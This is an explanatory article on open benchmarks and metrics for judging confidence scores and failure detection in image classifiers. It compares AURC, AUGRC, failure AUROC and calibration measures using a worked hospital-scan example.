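# Open Benchmarks and Tools for Testing Confidence Scores and Failure Detection

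## What a confidence score is for, and why results could not be compared

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a machine-learning model's prediction is to be right. It is mainly used to sort predictions, so that those with high scores are accepted automatically and those with low scores are sent to a person or discarded. Researchers have published many ways to compute such scores, mostly for image classifiers. For years they tested these methods on different data and models, with different measures of success, so readers had no good way to tell which method was best. Open benchmarks, which are public packages of data, models, competing methods and scoring code, are meant to make the results comparable. An early and broad one is FD-Shifts, which researchers at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg built for image classifiers.

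### A scan classifier with a doctor behind it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, one might take in chest X-rays and label each "pneumonia" or "clear". A second function gives each prediction a score, and a higher score means the prediction is more likely to be correct. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call any such function a confidence scoring function, or CSF, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the paper behind FD-Shifts. A hospital using the classifier would pick a threshold, accept predictions that score at or above it, and have a doctor read the other scans.

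Suppose a classifier reads ten scans and gives its predictions scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55. The predictions at 0.95 and 0.61 are wrong. Each prediction has a failure label, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a threshold of 0.7, the doctor receives the last three scans, catches the mistake at 0.61, and rereads two scans that the classifier had right. The mistake at 0.95 is a silent failure, which is a wrong prediction that the system accepts because its score is above the threshold. Failure detection means withholding low-scoring predictions in order to catch the wrong ones. Computing a failure label requires the true diagnosis, so these labels are available in testing, but in daily use the hospital has only the scores.

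Only the order of the scores matters here. If all ten scores and the threshold were squared, the same three scans would still go to the doctor. So a CSF can be useful without being calibrated. In a calibrated CSF, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, a hospital can set its threshold on a batch of scans with known diagnoses, using a rule such as "refer 20% of cases" or "let at most 5% errors remain", without reading the scores as probabilities. This works as long as new scans resemble the batch. When they tried it on ordinary photographs, the error rate stayed within the promised limit on new images of the same kind but began to exceed it once they corrupted the images.

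Real evaluations work in much the same way. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether each of several scores for a chest X-ray classifier ranks correct decisions above failures, first on 3,081 held-out patients and then at outside sites.

### The softmax baseline

Most neural-network classifiers end in a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs (its logits) into one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest number. That number is also the obvious confidence score, and using it this way is called the softmax baseline.

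Using the top softmax probability as a confidence score looks like a bad idea because the numbers tend to be high. Softmax relies on exponentials, so a small rise in one logit can produce a large rise in the output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong predictions had an average top probability of 80%, so reading that figure as the chance of being right would be badly misleading.

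But the correct predictions scored higher still, so the scores were quite good for ranking predictions even though they were nearly useless as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the ranking with what is now often called the failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, where 50% is chance. It was 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 (a harder set with a hundred classes), and 82% on a set of film reviews.

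The score predates Hendrycks and Gimpel. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes it as neural-network folklore that had been around for years. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a set of standard tasks and explicitly invited others to beat the baseline on them. Beating it has proved hard. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still lists it as a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass", and when Jaeger and colleagues ran FD-Shifts, no published method they tested beat it across a realistic range of failures.

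More recently, a method that incorporates the softmax score has begun to outperform it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines the score with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images in the predicted class. The combination matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 pairings of a network with a shifted test condition. The gains were smallest where softmax already ranked well.

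### Four communities with one stated goal

Papers from four research fields open with nearly the same statement, that classifiers can fail without warning and their errors should be caught, but each field measured something quite different.

Misclassification detection is the most literal of these tasks. Researchers run a trained classifier on a test set from the same source as its training data and mark each prediction right or wrong. They then report how well the confidence score separates the two groups, usually as failure AUROC.

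Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input is unlike the training data. The usual test mixes the ordinary test images ("inliers") with images from another dataset ("outliers") and measures how well the score separates the two. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a method called ODIN greatly outperforms the softmax baseline on this test. The result does not depend on whether the classifier labelled the inliers correctly.

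Selective classification is the oldest of the four. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces its central idea, the option to reject a case, to a 1957 paper by Chow. The field pairs a classifier with a selection rule and reports two quantities. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, 70% in the ten-scan example, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted, one in seven. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave an algorithm that picks the threshold to guarantee a chosen risk with high probability. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the algorithm could accept almost 60% of the images and guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right class would be missing from the network's top five guesses for only 2% of those accepted.

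Predictive uncertainty quantification has a broader and somewhat vaguer aim. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wanted estimates from which a user could judge when to trust an output, and they measured accuracy and calibration as the test data drifted away from the training data. Work in this field often uses scoring rules that combine calibration with ranking. These rules need a full set of class probabilities, so they cannot evaluate a CSF that outputs, say, a distance.

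As a result, some methods with a lot in common had never been compared. Jaeger and colleagues name three that add a learned confidence output to a classifier: ConfidNet from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification, and a method by DeVries and Taylor from OOD detection. Recent work still treats these problems separately. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) covers three of them, but tests each one separately and reports separate results.

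### Three pitfalls and what each one requires

Jaeger and colleagues sort the trouble into three pitfalls and derive one requirement from each.

**Inconsistent task definitions.** Studies used separate metrics and baselines. A less visible problem is that some confidence scoring functions (CSFs) change the classifier. A method may need an extra term in the training objective, or dropout (switching off random units of the network), and the retrained classifier then makes different mistakes. Those mistakes supply the failure labels, so the method changes the labels used to test it.

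In the ten-scan example, the two errors have scores of 0.95 and 0.61, and the failure AUROC is 56%, barely above chance. Suppose a rival CSF comes with a change in training, and the new classifier also misreads the scans at 0.66 and 0.55, with all ten scores unchanged. The classifier now gets six scans right instead of eight, but the failure AUROC rises to 83% because the new errors are at the bottom of the list, where they are easy to spot. The doctor still gets the same three scans, and the same silent failure still gets through.

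Requirement R1 is therefore to use a single standardized score that applies to any CSF and accounts for its effect on the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues chose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverages and correctly gets worse in the example above. This choice can change which method scores best. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranks errors better than a method that averages softmax outputs over repeated runs with dropout, but the dropout method's classifier makes fewer errors and has the better AURC.

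Shin and Kim say they adopt this protocol, but their main metric is excess AURC, which subtracts the best AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy and so removes the effect that R1 requires. This does little harm in their case because their method leaves the classifier unchanged, so all the scores they compare on a given network are tested on the same errors. The objection would fully apply to a method that retrains the network.

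**A narrow range of failure sources.** The scan classifier can fail on an ordinary X-ray. It can also fail because the image is blurred or comes from a different scanner at another hospital. Researchers call these changes covariate shifts, and the correct label is still among the available answers. If the scan shows a disease that was not among the training classes, a new-class shift, every available answer is wrong. With a few exceptions, such as Ovadia and colleagues, researchers in three of the four fields tested only on ordinary images, while those in OOD detection tested only on new classes. They left out most covariate shifts, which a hospital would probably expect to cause much of its trouble. The omission is a little hard to excuse, because work on making classifiers robust had already produced plenty of datasets with such shifts. Under R2, tests should cover a varied and finely graded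 set of failure sources, like the ones robustness benchmarks use.

**Testing for outliers when the aim is to find errors.** Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a kind absent from its training data, an OOD test may still count the image as an outlier and reward a low confidence score. If it labels an ordinary bear "ape", the OOD test rewards a high score, because the bear is an inlier.

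It is also unclear where outliers begin. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the images stop belonging to the original distribution. They also simulated a perfect outlier detector, which is easy to do because the test labels are known. Even with new-class outliers, the easiest case for such a detector, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of their experiments. With brightened, blurred or pixelated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions. The exact percentages depend on how many errors the classifier makes on inliers, but a perfect outlier detector always misses those errors because it accepts every inlier.

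Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods built on a classifier are poorly suited even to finding outliers, since a network learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a popular feature-distance score to detect dogs. The score's AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

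R3 therefore requires judging CSFs by a classifier's errors when the goal is to catch those errors. Anomaly detection often involves no classifier, and in those cases an outlier label is the right one to judge by. Some regulators also want outlier monitoring for its own sake. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency among the authorities that stress the need for it.

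Researchers disagree about whether one score is enough to detect both errors and outliers. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept that tests should cover both together, but they propose two scores with separate thresholds, one to reject outliers and one to reject doubtful predictions on the rest. In their example, a training method called CutMix made a network better at flagging outliers but worse at ranking its own errors, so the two goals conflicted. One of their new metrics searches for the best pair of thresholds on the test data itself. Two scores therefore cannot do worse than one on that metric, and its results need to be read with some care. A more informative finding is that the second score helped a good deal when the outliers were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

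### The parts of an open framework

A better metric alone cannot meet all three requirements, because a comparison can go wrong at any step from choosing the images to calculating the final number. An open framework addresses each of these steps.

| Part | What it holds constant | In FD-Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | What counts as a failure, and the rule for accepting a prediction | The classifier's own errors; accept if the score reaches the threshold |
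| Metrics | How scores and failure labels become one number | AURC as the main metric |
| Baselines | The rivals that every new method must face | The softmax baseline, plus methods from all four fields |
| Datasets | The images, the split into training and test sets, and the shifts | Six image collections, with corruptions, unseen subclasses and new classes |
| Code and saved outputs | The arithmetic, and the predictions that go into it | Public code and trained models |

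*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark that adds deliberately manipulated images, divides the list differently. It has four layers (data, methods, evaluation, and reporting with storage) and puts protocols and metrics together in the evaluation layer.

The network also has to stay the same across methods. In FD-Shifts, the CSFs share a classifier architecture and training procedure, apart from changes that a method needs and a few settings, such as dropout, that the researchers chose separately for each method on validation data. Any remaining difference in accuracy should then come mostly from the CSF, which is what R1 requires. If each prediction is saved with its score and the true label, anyone can later apply a new metric to an old method without retraining the network.

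## Metrics: what each one rewards

Every metric for failure detection uses the same saved data, a confidence score and a failure label for each prediction. Some metrics depend only on the order of the scores, others on their numerical values, and several also depend on how many errors the classifier made. Two metrics can therefore rank the same pair of methods in opposite orders even when both are calculated correctly.

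### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC depends on order alone. To compute it, researchers pair each correct prediction with each wrong one and count the pairs in the right order:

failure AUROC = (pairs where the correct prediction scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (correct predictions × wrong predictions)

Failure AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher score. In the ten-scan example, eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The errors have the third- and ninth-highest scores, so two correct predictions outrank the first error and seven outrank the second. The failure AUROC is therefore 9/16, or 0.56. This equals the area under the curve that gives the metric its name, which plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold falls.

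Failure AUROC does not measure how many errors a model makes, so a high score can be badly misleading. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms and signs. For the rarest diseases, one model's stated confidence had a high failure AUROC of 0.90, but none of the eight models put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. If a clinic accepted the most confident 10% of answers for these diseases, more than half would be wrong, even if every right answer were ranked above every wrong one, because at most 4.6% of all the answers are right. In general, the accuracy of the accepted predictions cannot exceed the overall accuracy divided by the coverage.

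### Calibration and proper scoring rules

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by score, compare the accuracy in each bin with the average score there, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

ECE values from different papers are not always comparable because the number of bins varies. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 15 bins, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, uses 10.

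A low ECE does not mean that a score is good at catching errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with a simulation of two models that always predict the same labels. For each of 10,000 predictions, the simulation draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and makes the prediction correct with probability x. Model 1 reports x as its score, so it is calibrated. Model 2 reports 0.9 + 0.1x, so all its scores lie between 0.9 and 1 even though about half of its predictions are wrong.

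The ECE was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, whose average score of 0.95 was far above its accuracy. The failure AUROC was 0.82 for both. Compressing the scores into the top tenth of the scale doesn't change their order, so a hospital using Model 2 would only need a higher threshold.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated on a test set and still be useless for deciding which predictions to withhold. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that the ECE is zero if every prediction gets the same score, equal to the classifier's accuracy on the test set.

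Recalibrating a model usually does little for failure detection. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the logits by one constant, and Bernhardt and colleagues say that this leaves failure detection unchanged. That is exactly true with two classes. With three or more, the top softmax probability depends on all the logits, so the division can change how some predictions rank by confidence, though Herzog and colleagues note that this kind of recalibration rarely does so. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates five sources of the gap between a real system and one that ranks its predictions perfectly. One is ranking error, which recalibration cannot reduce if it keeps the scores in the same order.

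Scoring rules, which mix calibration with ranking, are penalties on stated probabilities. A rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when those probabilities are the true ones. Two are in wide use:

negative log-likelihood = average over predictions of −ln(probability given to the true class)

Brier score = average over predictions of the sum, over all classes, of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others

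The negative log-likelihood gives a penalty of 0.69 when a classifier assigns the true class a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. The penalty for a probability of zero would be infinite, so *ShiftGuard* raises every probability to at least 10⁻¹⁵, which caps the penalty for a single prediction at about 34.5.

Both rules are reasonable for judging forecasts, but they suit failure detection less well. A Brier score computed on two outcomes, right and wrong, is 0.17 for Bernhardt and colleagues' Model 1 and 0.44 for Model 2, yet with suitable thresholds the two models would send exactly the same cases to a doctor. Jaeger and colleagues object to scoring rules because a method can improve its score by fixing its calibration without catching any more errors.

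### Risk-coverage curves and the areas under them

A risk-coverage curve reflects both ranking and accuracy. Researchers accept predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and at each step record the selective risk, which is the error rate among the predictions accepted so far. The steps for the ten scans are as follows.

| Scans accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
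|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 20.0% | 20% |

If R(k) is the selective risk after k acceptances out of N, then

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) ÷ N

The AURC for the ten scans is 0.164. Random scores would give an average AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, which is 0.2 here.

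Excess AURC is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same predictions, which a score reaches by ranking all the errors last. With two errors in ten, that minimum is 0.031, so the scans have an excess AURC of 0.133. In practice, the subtraction does not completely remove the effect of accuracy, and where it does, it can make a worse method look better. The rival method from the earlier example adds two easy errors, which worsens AURC from 0.164 to 0.208 but lowers excess AURC from 0.133 to 0.095.

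A further variant, normalized AURC, divides the excess by the gap between random and perfect ordering:

normalized AURC = (AURC − best AURC) ÷ (error rate − best AURC)

Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. When all the scores come from the same classifier, AURC and both of its variants rank them identically, but failure AUROC can rank them differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), a change to one score improved normalized AURC on seven of ten test sets, while AUROC changed only slightly, improving on some sets and worsening on others.

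The last column of the table is generalized risk, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes to replace selective risk when averaging over thresholds. It divides the errors among accepted predictions by all N predictions, while selective risk divides them by the accepted predictions only. With seven scans accepted, the selective risk is one in seven and the generalized risk is one in ten. Traub and colleagues argue that the two metrics meet different needs. A patient whose scan the system has already accepted should care about selective risk, the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that a new case will end as a silent failure, so it should matter more to someone comparing methods before a threshold is chosen.

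AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk curve. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better. With straight lines between the points, which is the trapezoidal rule, the ten scans have an AUGRC of 0.09. There is also a simple way to read it: AUGRC is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the more confident one is wrong. (Traub and colleagues give nearly this reading but leave out the half.)

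Some software averages the last column instead of joining the points with the trapezoidal rule, which gives 0.10 for the same scans. The documentation for *SCODAUGRC*, a routine in the open-source library TorchUncertainty, describes this version. The two results differ by the error rate divided by 2N, which is negligible for thousands of predictions. But *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), which uses the trapezoidal rule, warns that the choice between versions can change a comparison.

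### Whether accuracy should count

Bernhardt and colleagues use failure AUROC and error rates taken from ROC curves. They avoid risk-coverage curves, which also reward classifier accuracy. Their example is a deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks and usually makes fewer errors than a single network. Those fewer errors would lower its risk-coverage curve even if its confidence scores were no better at separating right from wrong predictions. A reader could then credit the scores with an improvement that came from the classifier.

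Jaeger and colleagues start from the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion, because some methods, like the rival in the ten-scan example, raise their failure AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC would expose the problem, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two, whereas AURC has a built-in weighting.

Traub and colleagues, whose group includes Jaeger, agree that accuracy should count. With AUGRC the weighting can be written down exactly. If an error is simply a wrong label, and acc is the accuracy,

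AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² ÷ 2

The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds to the AUGRC. The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking still lets some errors through, because a threshold low enough to accept every prediction also accepts every error.

Suppose one system has an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.90. Its AUGRC is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10² ÷ 2 = 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014. Another system has an accuracy of 0.95 and a failure AUROC of 0.85. Its AUGRC is 0.15 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05² ÷ 2, or about 0.0084. Averaged over all coverages, the first system has 14 silent failures per 1,000 cases and the second has about 8. Failure AUROC correctly ranks the first system's confidence scores higher, but the second system is safer on average. Its failure AUROC would have to fall to about 0.73 before its AUGRC was as high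 as the first system's.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bernhardt and colleagues want to know which score best recognises errors, while Jaeger and colleagues want to know which complete system lets the fewest errors through. For AUGRC, the disagreement disappears when all the scores come from one fixed classifier, because the accuracy in the formula is then constant and AUGRC always ranks the scores in the same order as failure AUROC. Jiang and colleagues make this point and found that the formula held to within 0.00001 on their own results. They conclude that AUGRC cannot serve as an independent check on a comparison that already uses AUROC.

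AURC can still disagree with failure AUROC on a fixed classifier, and the reason is the way it weights individual errors.

### The weight of a confident error

For example, a classifier might make ten predictions and get two wrong. In ordering A, the errors are its most and least confident predictions, at confidence ranks 1 and 10. In ordering B, the errors are in the middle, at ranks 5 and 6.

Orderings A and B each put eight of the 16 pairs in the right order, so both have a failure AUROC of 0.5. In the trapezoidal AUGRC, an error at rank r adds (N − r + ½) ÷ N². Ordering A therefore gets 0.095 + 0.005 = 0.10, and ordering B gets 0.055 + 0.045 = 0.10.

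Ordering A has an average selective risk (AURC) of 0.303, twice as bad as ordering B's 0.149. In ordering A, the risk starts at 100% because the only accepted prediction is wrong. It then falls to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, and ends at 2/10. In ordering B, the first four risks are zero and the rest are 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10.

AURC and AUGRC reward ranking improvements differently because their denominators differ. Moving an error from rank r down to rank r + 1 lowers AURC by 1 ÷ (N × r). In a list of ten, moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers AURC by 0.1, while moving it from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers AURC by about 0.011. Every such move lowers AUGRC by 0.01.

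AURC can make a worse system look better. Suppose a third system makes three errors, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. It is less accurate than ordering A and has a lower failure AUROC, at 0.43, so its AUGRC is worse, at 0.165 against 0.10. But its AURC is 0.259, which is better than ordering A's 0.303. Traub and colleagues construct a similar case with 20 predictions.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for large test sets. If a prediction is more confident than a share p of all predictions, AURC multiplies its error by −ln(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. AUGRC multiplies the error by p, because the system accepts the prediction at a share p of coverages. The table doubles the AUGRC weights so that both columns average 1 over the whole list.

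| Error is more confident than | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of predictions | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.00 |

On this scale, AURC gives an error more weight than AUGRC does only if the error is in roughly the most confident fifth of the list, but the difference is large near the very top. An error at the 99.9th percentile of confidence counts ten times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

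Traub and colleagues turn this complaint into five requirements for any metric that covers all thresholds. It should depend on both accuracy and ranking. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same, which they call monotonicity. Its measure of ranking should reflect how many swaps would put the list in perfect order, as AUROC does. The last two requirements are that it should accept any CSF and any measure of how bad an error is. They judge the existing metrics as follows.

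| Metric | Requirements it fails, according to Traub and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | Dependence on accuracy; monotonicity; any measure of error |
| AURC | Monotonicity; ranking by swaps |
| Excess AURC | Monotonicity; ranking by swaps; any measure of error |
| Negative log-likelihood, Brier score | Monotonicity; any CSF; any measure of error |
| AUGRC | None |

The list is sensible but not quite a neutral test. AUGRC was bound to pass the monotonicity requirement, because that requirement measures ranking quality by failure AUROC, and AUGRC is calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC. Someone who thinks confident errors should count for more than they do in failure AUROC would not accept that measure, and could also defend AURC in the example with three errors. A hospital that accepted only the three most confident predictions would get no errors from the three-error system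 and one from ordering A.

### How much the choice changes a ranking

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scoring functions from FD-Shifts by each metric to see whether the differences between metrics matter on real images. The top three changed depending on the metric on five of the six datasets.

That count probably overstates how often the choice of metric changes which methods come out on top, though the metric still matters. The count comes from average ranks over many resampled test sets. Some training settings were also selected using each metric, so part of the change reflects different trained networks. In the rankings Traub and colleagues list for the original test sets, the top three methods change on only three datasets, BREEDS (everyday photographs), CIFAR-10, and SVHN (house numbers). When both metrics use the same training settings, the top three change only on CIFAR-10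 and SVHN.

The CIFAR-10 result holds under both choices of settings. It compares Deep Gamblers, which uses its learned abstention output as the score, with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages class probabilities over repeated runs with dropout and scores each prediction by how concentrated the averaged probabilities are. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and the higher failure AUROC, yet AURC ranked it eighth and Monte Carlo dropout fifth. AUGRC ranked Deep Gamblers third and Monte Carlo dropout seventh.

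Much of the difference comes from four of the Deep Gamblers classifier's 446 errors, which had very high confidence and produced sharp peaks at the start of its selective risk curve. Traub and colleagues looked at the confident errors of both methods and found images that were hard to interpret or had the wrong label. If the label is wrong, the classifier may have been right, and AURC then penalizes a correct prediction more heavily the more confident it was. This is probably the strongest practical argument against AURC, since most large image collections contain some wrong labels.

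### Replies to AUGRC and its use since 2024

Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC but decided against using it as a main metric. They evaluate systems that detect malicious Android apps, where an analyst can inspect only a few apps each month. Confident errors are especially harmful here because the app stays accepted and no one inspects it. The researchers therefore use excess AURC, which gives such errors extra weight. They also note that equal failure AUROCs can correspond to different numbers of confident errors. This is true of orderings A and B, which also have equal AUGRCs.

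This is a fair reason to choose AURC, though it fits their set-up imperfectly. AURC's extra weight matters most at low coverage, when a system accepts only its most confident predictions. In their simulated deployment, the goal is to refer about 12% of apps to analysts, so coverage is close to 88%. Bad labels are also a concern here, since the labels come from antivirus programs and can change over time, although the dataset leaves out the most ambiguous apps. The choice of metric made little difference to their results, as the rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

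Herzog and colleagues also concede that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, and they report it alongside a standard measure of detection performance. Across ten classifiers and four variants of another system, the method that detected malware best never had the best excess AURC.

Zhou and colleagues describe the case for AUGRC and don't argue against it, but they keep AURC. They want to use AURC to train a classifier, and their formula makes that practical by expressing AURC as an average of weighted errors. They also show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased on finite samples, although the bias vanishes as the test set grows.

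With a binary failure label, neither AURC nor AUGRC reflects how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes far more harmful errors. The same holds for any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong predictions. A classifier that calls pneumonia "clear" and one that calls a clear scan "pneumonia" get the same AURC and AUGRC if their errors have the same ranks. Replacing the failure label with a severity score would fix this, and both metrics can use such scores. Traub and colleagues expect AURC to handle them less well, because a severe error near the top of the ranking would have both a high score and a large weight.

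AUGRC is now more widely used, but it has not replaced AURC. Traub and colleagues presented AUGRC in a NeurIPS spotlight in December 2024. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* has since used it as the metric for comparison. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both metrics. TorchUncertainty offers both, but its documentation still describes AURC as the main metric for selective classification. Three studies from November 2026 report AURC: *ShiftGuard*, *Beyond Accuracy* and the chest X-ray study *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

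*ShiftGuard* also reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and *Beyond Accuracy* reports the largest coverage that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions at 5%. Once a clinic knows its workload, these figures are closer to what it needs than the two area metrics, which count every coverage equally, including ones no clinic would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant part of the curve in such cases.

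The area under a curve can also rank two confidence scores differently from a measurement at one fixed point on it. Jiang and colleagues compared two scores for a program that matches disease names in medical text to database entries. One score had the better (lower) AUGRC, 0.102 against 0.113. But when the program accepted only its most confident 10% of matches, the other score was ahead by 8.2 percentage points, a lead within the margin of error.

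## Baselines: comparing methods on equal terms

How good a new confidence scoring function looks depends heavily on the baselines it is compared with. Almost any new method will beat an untuned score, or one that runs on a worse classifier, under any metric. A fair comparison needs the standard methods, each working about as well as it can, on classifiers that are as similar as possible.

### How the standard methods work

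Like the softmax baseline, predictive entropy and the maximum logit score need only one run of the network. Predictive entropy is −Σ p ln p over the class probabilities p. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely, so low entropy counts as high confidence. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, the network's raw output before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises this score by 5. Its proponents argue that the size of the logits helps in recognising unfamiliar images.

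FD-Shifts ran Monte Carlo dropout 50 times per image. The method's usual score is the highest class probability after averaging over the runs. A deep ensemble averages in the same way over separate networks, each trained from a different random starting point. An ensemble takes more compute, and FD-Shifts did not include one.

A classifier can give a wrong class a high probability, but the probability it gives the true class must then be fairly low. The true class's probability is unknown in daily use, so ConfidNet estimates it and uses the estimate as the confidence score. Researchers train a classifier, keep it fixed, and train extra layers on its internal features to minimise (c − p)², where c is the estimate and p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

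Deep Gamblers adds an abstention output to the list of classes and trains the whole network with the penalty

−ln(probability of the true class + probability of abstaining ÷ o)

The number o sets the penalty for abstaining. With o = 2.2, assigning all the probability to abstention gives a loss of ln 2.2, or 0.79, for any image. That is the best choice only if no class has more than a 1 in 2.2 chance (45%) of being right. A higher o discourages abstaining. The confidence score is one minus the abstention output.

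Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead of its outputs. Researchers compute the average feature vector μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image with features f, they compute (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) for each class and keep the smallest value. A smaller value means higher confidence. Shin and Kim argue that many feature-based scores add little to softmax because they measure how well the features separate the classes, which the softmax score already reflects.

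### Methods that change the errors

Researchers usually distinguish post-hoc scores, computed on a finished classifier, from methods that alter its training. For a fair test, it matters more whether a method can change the predicted labels, because that also changes which predictions count as failures.

| Method | What it needs beyond an ordinary classifier | Can it change the predicted labels? |
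|---|---|---|
| Softmax, entropy, maximum logit | Nothing | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features of the training images | No |
| ConfidNet | Extra layers, trained afterwards | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout, and many runs per image | Yes, through averaging |
| Deep ensemble | Several trained networks | Yes, through averaging |
| Deep Gamblers | Training with an abstention output | Yes, through training |

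Comparing failure AUROCs can mislead even when two classifiers are equally accurate, because they may make different errors. In the ten-scan example, the errors had scores of 0.95 and 0.61, and the failure AUROC was 56%. Suppose a different training method produces the same ten scores, but the classifier now gets the scan at 0.95 right and the scan at 0.55 wrong. It still gets eight of the ten right, yet the failure AUROC rises to 100%. The hospital is better off because the silent failure is gone, but the improvement comes from the training, not the score.

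Some metrics make it harder to compare methods on equal terms. Misclassification researchers often report average precision with errors as the positive class, and this metric rises when errors are more common. Jaeger and colleagues note that it typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier gets many images wrong.

FD-Shifts separated the effect of training from the effect of the score for Deep Gamblers by keeping the training and swapping the score. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, the abstention output had an AURC of 89.8 (FD-Shifts multiplies AURC by 1,000, as do the figures below). Averaged dropout softmax, on networks trained with the same penalty, had an AURC of 66.3, the best result for any method on a convolutional network. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.2% and 75.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the abstention output.

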